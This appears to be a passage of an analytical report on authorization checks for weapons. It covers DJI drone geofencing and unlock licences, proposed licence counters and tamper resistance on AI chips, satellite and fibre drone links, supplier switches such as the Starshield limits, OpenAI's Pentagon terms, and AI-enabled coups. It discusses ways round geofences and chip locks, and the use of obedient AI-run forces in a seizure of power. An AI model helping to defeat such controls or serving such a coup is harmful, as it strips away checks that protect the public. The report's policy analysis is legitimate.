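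### A map of forbidden places

In DJI's GEO system, the aircraft compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones (Fortune, 2015). According to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for app developers, an aircraft that reaches a restricted zone hovers at the edge, and the pilot cannot fly it any further with the control sticks. A 2015 update added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires.

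Once the map was on board, the aircraft could make this check without contacting anyone, but the map could go out of date. If a fire started after the last download, the map would not stop the aircraft from flying over it. If a licence was missing, the zone stayed closed. A device that loses contact therefore keeps applying its old rules, even after an action has been newly prohibited or permitted.

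If an army loads a weapon with a list of hospitals to avoid, the list does not protect a field hospital set up after launch. A list of areas where the weapon may attack does protect that hospital, unless it is inside one of those areas.

### A licence for a place and a period

A user who had a reason to fly in a closed zone could apply for a licence. DroneDeploy's *NFZ DJI Unlock Procedures*, written for customers of a drone-mapping company, describes the steps:

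1. The user logs in to DJI's website and enters the flight controller's serial number, the pilot's details and the coordinates of the site. Restricted zones may also require documents that prove authorization.
2. DJI approves the request.
3. The user turns on the drone, opens the DJI app and imports the licence to the aircraft.
4. The user switches the licence on, and the restriction lifts.

Each licence was tied to a particular aircraft. A guide on Manuals+, *Unlocking Steps on the DJI Fly APP for FPV*, tells users to pick the matching flight-controller serial number before importing a licence. DJI's *Remote Unlocking* lists the fields in a licence record, including an identifier, a type and a flag that shows whether the licences on the aircraft match those the server approved. That flag could reveal a withdrawn licence only while the aircraft was connected.

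*Sync DJI Custom Unlock License to Drone* warns that a licence with a future start date stays on the server until that date, so it cannot be loaded onto the drone early. A crew that left on Monday for a site without internet could not take along a licence that began on Wednesday. A weapon with this rule would need a link on the first day of every permission. Loading the licence early and having the weapon check the start date would remove that need, but the check would then depend on the weapon's clock being accurate.

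Licences could last up to one year for individuals and three years for verified organisations, according to *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone*, by the drone dealer heliguy. If DJI decided to withdraw a one-year licence a week after issuing it, an aircraft that stayed offline might keep using it for the other 51 weeks. Some business drones also had a much shorter unlock, which a user made by typing in a zone's number and which ended when the aircraft restarted. The aircraft needed no clock to enforce that limit, and every battery change ended the permission.

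### Altered software, and the end of enforcement

All these checks ran in software on an aircraft the user owned. People circulated modified software that removed the limits, and soldiers in the war in Ukraine have flown DJI drones with it. DJI's vetting of applications, however careful, had no effect on those drones.

DJI later stopped enforcing most of the limits. On 13 January 2025, it replaced its own map of the United States with FAA data and turned restricted zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that pilots near airports, power plants or the White House now receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly. DJI had made a similar change in parts of Europe in 2024. DroneXL (2025) said the change shifted responsibility to operators.

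DJI presents that shift as the purpose of the change. Its *Get The Facts* says the change follows the FAA's principle of operator responsibility and gives control back to pilots. It adds that GEO was always an educational tool and never an enforcement tool. That description is hard to accept for the restricted zones, where the aircraft stopped in mid-air whatever the pilot did.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, disagreed with the decision. The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing* reports his view that substantial evidence showed the old system had made aviation safer. DJI replied that the European change had produced no evidence of increased risk. Collisions with aircraft are rare, so a year or so without one is weak evidence of whether the risk rose.

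For an army, how DJI ended its flight limits matters as much as why. DJI both made the drones and approved flights in restricted zones, so with one update it could make drones across a whole country warn pilots instead of refusing to fly. A state that buys drones with the manufacturer's lock on them likewise depends on the manufacturer to keep that lock in place.

### A licence that counts down

Proposals for AI chips tie the check to the hardware to make it harder to remove. They were first meant to make smuggled chips useless. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a security module that blocks a chip unless it has an up-to-date licence. Researchers at RAND, another American research organisation, proposed a similar scheme that month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*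 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme's three parts: a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the licence runs out.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, its built-in software:

1. The chip starts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The firmware contains the regulator's public key.
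2. The chip checks its memory for an unused licence. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number and an allowance, such as 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles.
3. The chip verifies the regulator's signature, compares the named chip with its own identity, and confirms that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
4. It records the serial number in protected memory, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
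5. The meter falls with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

An allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of halting, so a one-day job would take 100 days.

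*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader design that could enforce licensing among other rules. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that goes in or out. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules and update them later. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could optionally blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months, so each update would act as a time-limited credential.

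### Why a counter needs no clock

An expiry date works only if the device's clock is right, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for guarantees that depend on time. To enforce a limit on the number of actions, a device needs only a counter that nobody can turn back, so neither false satellite time nor a delayed message can raise the limit.

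Like a timer, the counter must keep its value when it loses power, or the holder could renew the allowance by removing the battery. O'Gara and colleagues note that memory which keeps its contents without power is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot record every operation there. They suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power fails.

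Petrie's 2024 design avoids the difficulty by discarding any remaining allowance when the chip loses power. A later design, in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets the allowance to zero at every start. The chip then generates a random number, and the approver must sign a licence for that number. Old licences therefore can't be replayed, and the chip doesn't need to keep a record of them. However, the chip needs a newly signed licence after every restart, which it can't get during a communications blackout.

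O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring counters that burn one microscopic fuse for each unit counted, because a burned fuse is hard to restore. They think this would be practical only for events that are rare and never reach a high total. Such a counter would therefore suit a weapon better than an AI chip, which performs billions of operations a second. A weapon limited to three engagements would need only three fuses. It should burn each fuse just before it releases the munition, because otherwise someone could cut the power between the two steps and leave an attack uncounted. The drawback is that a misfire also uses up an engagement.

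### Three engagements or thirty days

Suppose a reusable drone drops one bomb per flight and can fly four times a day. A permit limited to three engagements would let its holder drop three bombs, while a permit limited to 30 days would allow up to 120.

| Limit on the drone | Most attacks in the first 30 days | Most attacks after a year in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | None, if the clock is right |
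| Three engagements | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | None, if the clock is right |

The three-attack limit caps the damage even if the holder has stopped the drone's clock, and the software can make at most three wrong strikes. But unused attacks never expire, so someone could hide the drone and use all three after a ceasefire.

The difference grows over a campaign. If an enemy captures ten drones a day and their credentials have an average of 30.5 days left, each drone could make about 122 attacks, or 1,220 for each day's captures. If each drone were also limited to three attacks, a day's captures could make at most 30. With a limit but no expiry, the enemy could stockpile captured drones, adding ten every day.

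A low limit on attacks can also leave a unit without a weapon it needs. Suppose a drone averages three justified attacks in a month without contact, and they occur at random. With a limit of three, the drone would lock too soon in about 35 per cent of such months. The approver would have to allow eight attacks to bring that risk below 1 per cent, and a captor might then get all eight. Setting the lifetime of a credential involves the same trade-off, measured in hours instead of attacks.

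A one-way drone can attack only once, so a limit of three engagements would have to be counted in the launcher, which might hold 20 drones and lock after releasing three. The designer also has to define an engagement. On a gun it could mean a round, a burst or a target, and a limit of three bursts restricts very little if one burst can use all the ammunition.

### Licences saved for later

The owner of an AI chip could stockpile licences and keep using the chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. In the 2024 design, Petrie suggests that, before granting more licences, the regulator require a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a real-time clock would help, because each licence could then have an activation deadline. However, the chip would again need trusted time, which counting had made unnecessary.

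An army about to enter a jammed area wants a stockpile of licences, so the approver cannot simply treat stockpiling as an attack. It can still track how many engagements it has authorized. If a unit has 20 drones and receives five licences for each, with three engagements per licence, the approver has authorized up to 300 engagements, even if it expects ten. If it instead gives each drone one licence and replaces it only after receiving a signed report that the drone has used it, no more than 60 authorized engagements are outstanding at any time. But the drone needs a link to send that report, so if it uses up its licence during a blackout, it stays locked until contact returns.

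### Stolen signing keys

A count does not stop someone who has stolen the approver's private key, because they can sign unlimited new licences. Petrie (2025) proposes keeping the keys in specialised secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

Suppose three offices each hold a signing key, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year. If any one key can sign a licence alone, the chance that a thief can issue licences is about 3 per cent. Requiring two signatures lowers it to about 0.03 per cent. Requiring all three would lower it further, but would also block more legitimate licences when offices are unreachable. If each office is out of contact 5 per cent of the time, requiring two signatures blocks a legitimate licence 0.7 per cent of the time, and requiring all three blocks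 it 14 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the offices fail independently, which would not be true in a coup or if their shared equipment had a flaw.

Recovering from the theft of a signing key is harder. In Petrie's 2025 design, the manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the chip so that a holder cannot substitute another, but then the owner can only change the key after a theft by replacing the chip. In the 2024 design, a firmware update can install a new key, but a weapon in a blackout would go on accepting licences signed by the thief. If every copy of the signing key were lost, no one could renew a licence. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded.

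### Physical attack

Someone with the chip in a laboratory can attack the meter, the throttle or the circuit that checks signatures. CNAS acknowledged that commercial security features are not generally designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. RAND wrote, in a report that Ansari quotes, that the security features of Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

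In 2025 Petrie responded with a design that replaces the single lock with thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic, so an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without breaking what they control. Suppose the attacker must bypass 5,000 blocks, and each bypass has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact. The chance that the chip still works afterwards is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent.

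A flaw common to every block would invalidate this calculation, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the approver share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for the next licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

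Petrie aims for fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay that small once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Other defenders of licensing accept that some attacks will succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firmware locks as a way to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips. Ansari argues that a lock is good enough if breaking it costs companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if an attack by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find.

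This standard suits AI training much better than weapons. Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, because a few chips cannot train a leading model. If each chip took ten hours to unlock, unlocking 10,000 would take 100,000 hours. But someone who captured a drone with a similar lock would have a usable weapon after ten hours. Traces of tampering would not help either, because the captor will not let anyone inspect the drone.

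### Chips already sold, and how soon new ones could work

Licensing does not restrict chips that are already in use without it. In 2024, Petrie proposed adding it through a firmware update, which exporters could require for future purchases or warranty coverage. Companies that want more chips would have a reason to comply, but smugglers would not. The 2025 design needs new hardware, and Petrie concedes that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for about three years. Armies keep many weapons for decades, so weapons without a licence check would remain in service for much longer.

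Estimates of when chip licensing could be ready depend on how secure it has to be. In 2024 Petrie thought that developers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that existing chips might have it within a year. This assumed hardware features that Nvidia's public documents suggested the H100 had. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years of work. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues said they were confident that some variant of the guarantee processor was feasible, but that early versions might have to compromise on security.

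By April 2026, hardware-enforced licensing was still a research project. Ansari placed it among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some commercial chips do have licensed functions. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have. Those customers have a contract with Intel and can buy the feature, so the product is weak evidence of how well a lock would resist an enemy.

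### Could a weapon's processor carry one?

The basic check would fit on a small microcontroller. One with 64 kilobytes of static memory uses about 3.1 million transistors for that memory alone, at the usual six per bit, and one of Petrie's blocks would add little more than 1 per cent to that. But 1,000 blocks would need about 13 times as many transistors as the memory, so a small chip cannot have the massive redundancy that protects a large one. It would have to rely on one or a few well-shielded blocks. That is a concern because Ansari cites tests that keep finding flaws in the protected areas of embedded processors.

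University researchers have looked for cheaper methods. *SRAM Imprinting for System Protection and Differentiation* presents a technique that can use the lasting changes that ageing causes in ordinary memory to identify individual chips and support time-limited licences that the hardware enforces. It might suit processors too cheap for special security circuits, but a time-limited licence would not restrict attacks made before it expired.

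A weapon's licence should count releases rather than computing cycles, with the counter in the circuit that releases or detonates the munition. A half-hour flight at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 2.7 trillion cycles, so Petrie's example licence would cover about 370 flights. An allowance small enough to restrict attacks would run out while the drone was still searching.

The lock's position also matters because the part that contains it may be replaceable. A company that trains AI models needs the licensed chip because nothing else is as fast, but a drone's holder could replace a locked computer with any ordinary one that can steer. Petrie and colleagues, considering guarantee processors for military drones, call it "a very difficult problem" to make sure that nobody can swap out the chip in a conflict. A lock deep inside the warhead, as in later permissive action links, would still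 work after the computer was replaced. A captor could still remove the warhead and fit another explosive, which is easy on a small drone and much harder on a guided missile.

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a signed, counted licence on a weapon processor. Related technology may be in service, since CNAS (December 2024) wrote that defence products already widely use variants of hardware-enabled mechanisms. But that category is broad enough to include the feature that keeps unauthorized apps off an iPhone.

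An international rule requiring such counters is unlikely soon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons faces severe political challenges, while verification in data centres could be possible within a few years. A state does not need a treaty to control its own weapons. Its engineers could begin with a missile fuze that accepts signed licences, then test whether the count survives power cuts, whether the fuze still rejects used licences after months without contact, and whether it stays locked when someone replaces the guidance computer.

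## Keeping the check live: cables, satellite terminals and cloud-only AI

Licences and counters limit what a weapon can do after it loses its link. An army can instead try to keep the link by trailing a cable behind the weapon or using satellites that are hard to jam. A supplier can also refuse to provide anything that works without a connection, as OpenAI says it did in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. These arrangements give different people the power to intervene, and not all of those people can stop the weapon itself.

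### A drone on a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. The fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia used them against the only supply route behind Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in that campaign, and Sutea attributes this partly to the drones.

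A fibre-optic cable lets a drone do almost all of the authorization checking that jamming would prevent over radio. A signal takes about 0.2 milliseconds to travel 20 kilometres of fibre and back, so the drone could send a fresh challenge and receive a signed reply at any moment before impact. A withdrawal of permission would arrive just as quickly. The drone could also fail closed, refusing to strike if it loses contact, without enemy jammers being able to trigger that refusal.

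But the fibre does not check anyone's identity, so whoever has the control station can fly the drone. The fibre also reaches only as far as the pilot. If the approver sits at a headquarters 50 kilometres further back, the link between them may still depend on a radio or a satellite terminal.

### Range, weight, price and losses

Most Ukrainian units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces receive new fiber-optic drone with record strike range* (2026) reports that Ukraine adopted the Ptashka, a model with a range of up to 50 kilometres, in March. By November a Chinese company was selling 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market, according to Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026). A reel on sale is weaker evidence of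 range than a drone in service, because a drone still has to lift the reel and the fibre has to survive the flight.

A spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda, and the Kyiv Independent notes that a drone needs a larger frame to carry one. If a 20-kilometre spool weighs one kilogram and weight is proportional to length, a 100-kilometre spool would weigh five kilograms, leaving a small quadcopter little or no capacity for a warhead.

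In 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier says that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost $300 and now costs $2,500. Data centres are competing for the same fibre, but raw fibre explains only a small part of the increase. Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 to $5.83 a kilometre, which adds $175 to the cost of 50 kilometres. The rest may reflect a shortage of spools wound well enough for drones.

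No overall loss rate appears to be public. The soldiers who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda describe defects more than enemy action. One crew made three or four supply runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out not to work. An officer recalls units assembling spools, drones and ground stations by hand, and says many of the drones then crashed "for no obvious reason". Fibre can also kink or wind unevenly on the reel. 404 Media describes 150-metre fences of spinning barbed wire meant to catch and cut it. Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones* explains that when the fibre breaks, the pilot loses both control and video.

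Longer cables increase this risk. If each kilometre had a 1 per cent chance of breaking, a drone would complete a 20-kilometre flight 82 per cent of the time, a 50-kilometre flight 61 per cent and a 100-kilometre flight 37 per cent.

Use of fibre-optic drones has grown anyway, though unevenly. An officer told Ukrainska Pravda in January that they made up at most 15 per cent of drones across the whole front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they were 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The two figures cover different forces, and the soldier who complained about prices in May thought the army as a whole was using fewer than before.

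### Where a cable cannot go

Cables suit short flights in places with poor radio reception. Pilots fly cable-controlled drones into hangars and through forest, and Russian crews use a model called Knyaz Vandal for ambushes. The pilot can watch the target until the drone hits it.

For a strike 200 kilometres behind the front, the fibre alone would cost $10,000 at the soldier's price of $50 a kilometre, and at a 1 per cent risk per kilometre it would arrive intact 13 per cent of the time. Drones that chase other drones need speed and sharp turns, and Taifun lists sudden manoeuvres among the things a cable restricts. A patrol of several hours, like the one over the valley, would need a far longer spool and a larger battery to carry it. Even a drone that only flies out and back needs twice the fibre of a one-way flight, because the spool keeps unwinding on the way home.

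Roy Gardiner, an open-source analyst, told 404 Media that a Starlink antenna, which is destroyed in the attack, now costs less than the longest spools of fibre. He also expects the fibre shortage to speed up work on drones that control themselves. An army that cannot afford the cable may therefore give up the live check.

### Registering every Starlink terminal in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, lets a pilot control a drone live at ranges no cable can match. Ukraine has relied on it since 2022. Russia never had official access, but its troops obtained terminals through third countries and front men. By the end of 2025 they were fitting the terminals to drones that could strike 80 kilometres behind the lines, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Jamming did little against these drones, so Ukraine asked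 SpaceX to stop serving them.

Interfax-Ukraine reports that the first measure was a speed limit. According to Kolomychenko, terminals shut down above 90 kilometres an hour. The government then adopted a whitelist, under which SpaceX would serve only terminals that Ukraine had verified.

The rule covered soldiers, businesses and private citizens. In *Countering russian drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners to supply the terminal's kit number and electronic identifier, with their account number if they had it. Communications officers entered military terminals in DELTA, the armed forces' digital platform. Businesses and public servants applied through the government portal Diia. Civilians had to visit an administrative service centre with identity papers, and anyone with several terminals had to bring them all.

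SpaceX activated the list on 5 February and disconnected every unregistered terminal in Ukraine, including the occupied areas, according to DroneXL (2026). This was an authorization check on the link. Because a terminal needs continuous service from the network, SpaceX can withdraw permission without having to get a notice through to the drone, which is the usual weakness of revocation.

The check identified terminals but not the people using them. Kolomychenko describes Russian efforts to recruit Ukrainians to register smuggled terminals, and one investigator's warning that soldiers might alter serial numbers. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian cyber unit exploited the demand for registration by running a fake service, to which Russian soldiers sent sensitive battlefield data and often money.

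### What the cut-off achieved, and whom it hit by mistake

On the day of the cut-off, DroneXL reported that Russian command had collapsed in several sectors. In bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), a source in Ukraine's General Staff reported only fewer assaults in some areas. Kolomychenko, writing almost three weeks later, expected slower communications and trouble transmitting drone video, but "not the collapse of command systems", because Russian units still had military radio and fixed lines. Her account is the most credible because she had more time to judge and wasn't speaking for either side in the war.

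The effect on Russian drones is harder to measure. The speed limit and the whitelist denied them one live link, but Russia found others. In October, *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described long-range Russian drones that struck Kyiv precisely by using mesh networks, in which aircraft relay one another's signals.

The speed of the operation caused problems for Ukrainian users. The first list covered only terminals that owners had submitted by the end of 3 February, according to the Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification*. Owners who applied later could wait up to 48 hours. Power cuts had overloaded the service centres, where queues formed early in the morning. Owners could not check whether a terminal was on the list, and the ministry would not yet explain how to appeal.

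Kolomychenko says Ukraine's military had acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals. If it had 200,000 and clerks left out or mistyped one in 100, the check would have cut off 2,000 of the military's own terminals. The units using them would have lost their connection even without Russian jamming.

### The same limit on Ukraine's own drones

SpaceX acted on Ukraine's list in February. In October, Ukrainian drones lost their connection overnight and without warning. Many of them used Starshield, SpaceX's military network, which Ukraine accesses through an agreement with the US government.

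*'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that moving Starlink terminals lost their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour. One pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour, long enough for a drone to travel 300 to 670 metres. A commander said the speed cap had stopped his unit's Hornet strikes, including some in which one Starlink-equipped drone relayed signals to the others.

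Ten days later, Ukraine's defence minister said Starshield had regained its speed (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*). A presidential adviser disagreed, saying a cap of 161 kilometres an hour (100 mph) remained (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). On 12 November, President Zelensky reported the same cap along the entire front (Reuters, 2026, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*). A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the disruption had grown over three days until every mission failed (2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*).

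Military sources said that by 27 November the Starshield speed limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). They described very heavy drone losses on some missions and said others were cancelled.

A drone flying at 161 kilometres an hour takes about 75 minutes to reach a target 200 kilometres away, and air defences have all that time to shoot it down. At twice the speed, it takes 37 minutes. An interceptor held to the limit cannot catch Russia's jet-powered drones, which fly at about 400 kilometres an hour. The limit therefore stopped drones that protected Ukrainian power stations as well as drones that attacked Russian depots.

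### Who held the switch?

Musk wrote on 14 October that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. The next day, two American officials and a Western one said that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine had come from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Musk denied ordering it. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied in November that restrictions existed and blamed a technical problem (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, Cook, 2026).

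Someone probably set this limit, though who did is disputed. A technical fault is unlikely because the link worked normally when Ukraine sent vehicles with Starshield terminals to other parts of Europe for speed tests. Faults also rarely start at a round number of miles per hour or follow the edge of occupied territory.

Musk did claim responsibility in the case of the commercial service, saying that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole". AP's *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials rejected the accusation. Musk said the terms allowed defensive use, but the passage that Silverman quotes says Starlink is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Under that wording, using Starlink on an interceptor would be as doubtful as using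 it on a bomber.

Suppliers have held vetoes over allies' weapons before. American officers withheld the codes for nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, but the crews knew before take-off that they needed a code, whereas Ukrainian pilots discovered the speed cap when their drones stopped responding. Unlike the nuclear code, which controlled a particular weapon, the cap applied to anything moving fast, regardless of its target or who had approved the mission.

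*Elon Musk admits closing Starlink ‘loophole’ in rant against ‘warmongers’* (Kelty, 2026) reports that Musk has also written that Ukraine's front line "would collapse immediately" without Starlink, adding that this was not a threat. A government that depends so heavily on a supplier has good reason to build drones that can finish a mission without the link. Each use of the switch strengthens that reason, and the switch cannot restrain drones that don't need the link.

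### OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon faced a similar dependence on companies that supply AI. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected what the department called its "best and final offer".

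President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, and Hegseth moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic said it would fight any such label in court. Within hours of that statement, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its own models on the department's classified networks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. An administration official said Anthropic could have taken the same compromise. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had not reached the deal. It opposed the label and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

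OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines" that bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions. The company says it supplies the models only through the cloud. It does not put them on edge devices, meaning computers on or near the equipment they serve, because this might allow their use in autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI also says it runs and updates its own safeguards, keeps cleared staff involved, and could terminate the contract if the government broke it.

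The contract language is narrower than the red line on weapons. It allows "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and according to the Arms Control Association, the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined.

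OpenAI replies that the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so a later change would not loosen it. The published language cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control gives no date. Because Trump ordered a new directive in June, the two sides could later disagree about which policy applies.

The language OpenAI and the department added on 2 March concerned surveillance and intelligence agencies, not weapons. In its summer account, the Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unprecedented for a prominent American technology firm. The June memorandum bars companies from being able to disable military AI, which is hard to reconcile with a supplier keeping "full discretion" over its safeguards. Ukraine's experience with Starshield shows why an army would worry about that discretion.

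### What cloud-only supply keeps off a weapon

OpenAI argues that cloud-only supply rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on an edge device. This is correct for a weapon without a link, since a jammed drone cannot send a picture to a model in a data centre. Cloud-only supply also prevents an enemy who captures a drone from getting a copy of the model.

But a drone with a working link does not need the model on board. It could send a picture of two trucks from five kilometres away, three minutes' flight at 100 kilometres an hour, and receive a choice between them within seconds. A small program on the drone could steer the last few metres, which would need faster responses. OpenAI would have to rely on its filters, its staff and the contract to prevent this use, because keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent it.

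Work done before launch leaves a larger gap. Suppose analysts use a cloud model at 05:00 to sort reconnaissance pictures and draft a list of 200 targets. An officer approves the list, a technician loads it into a batch of drones, and the drones take off at 06:00. If OpenAI cuts off access at 07:00, the analysts can't use the model to draft another list, but the drones already have this one and can attack all day under jamming without contacting the model.

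The published contract language has no clause on target lists or mission files. It bars the system from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval, but the officer has given that approval. If the officer reviewed 200 targets in an hour, each got an average of 18 seconds. Whether that counts as human judgement depends on the department's rules, not on where the model runs.

OpenAI's restriction applies only to its own models, and a drone can run a different model on board, as a drone did in the Swedish test at Karlskoga. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without a supplier, so no company can switch it off. A cloud model might even help to build the onboard software, by writing code or labelling training pictures, unless its safeguards blocked the request.

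### Stopping the link and stopping the weapon

| Arrangement | Who can intervene | How fast | What a blackout does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | The pilot, or anyone who can reach the pilot | Under a second once the pilot decides | Jamming does nothing to the cable; a break ends control |
| Drone with a satellite terminal | The pilot; the network's operator, or a government that directs it, can cut the link | About a second for the pilot; almost at once for the network | The pilot loses control and the drone follows its own fallback |
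| Cloud-only AI model | The supplier can stop the model, but not the weapon | Seconds for an automatic filter; probably much longer to end a contract | No new answers arrive; targets already loaded stay valid |

When friendly troops capture the radar vehicle at 10:00, a pilot on a cable can turn the drone away as soon as someone passes on the news, provided the valley is within about 20 kilometres. A pilot on a satellite link can do the same from much farther away. If an AI company shuts down its model at 10:00, that does not protect the troops in the vehicle, because the drone already carries the description "radar vehicle".

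A satellite company could make matters worse by cutting the link to a drone. The troops are safe if the drone locks its weapon when it loses contact, but if its software is set to finish the attack alone, the cut disconnects the only person who could have called it off. A supplier who wants the power to stop a weapon would therefore have to insist that it fail closed, meaning that it locks when it loses contact, and test that it does before connecting the terminal.

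## When the commander is the one to be checked

A permissive action link restrains a bomber's crew but not the president, who can always order the code released. Most authorization checks have the same limit. They protect a state's weapons from thieves, enemies and mistakes, but they treat whoever heads the chain of command as the approver. If that person turns automated force on the public or the constitution, the signatures and credentials will all be valid. Stopping them would require a refusal from outside the chain of command, and it would have to hold against people who possess the weapons, run the transmitters and employ the technicians.

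### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research group Forethought, sets out the danger. In a podcast interview about the report, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers seize power abruptly, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on the office one by one. Venezuela went from a healthy democracy to an autocracy through an executive coup. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well, and Davidson expects AI to make executive coups easier.

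A leader who controlled powerful AI and denied it to opponents could outmanoeuvre them. AI could also replace the people whose help a leader now needs to seize power. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too, so a president could hardly count on them for that help. Robots that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties were programmed into them, and Davidson says current law might allow a government to make them obey the head of state. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he calls "very made up".

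A plotter may not need many robots. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. The lack of opposition then makes the claim seem true. A tenth of the army can succeed this way if the rest don't know what their colleagues think.

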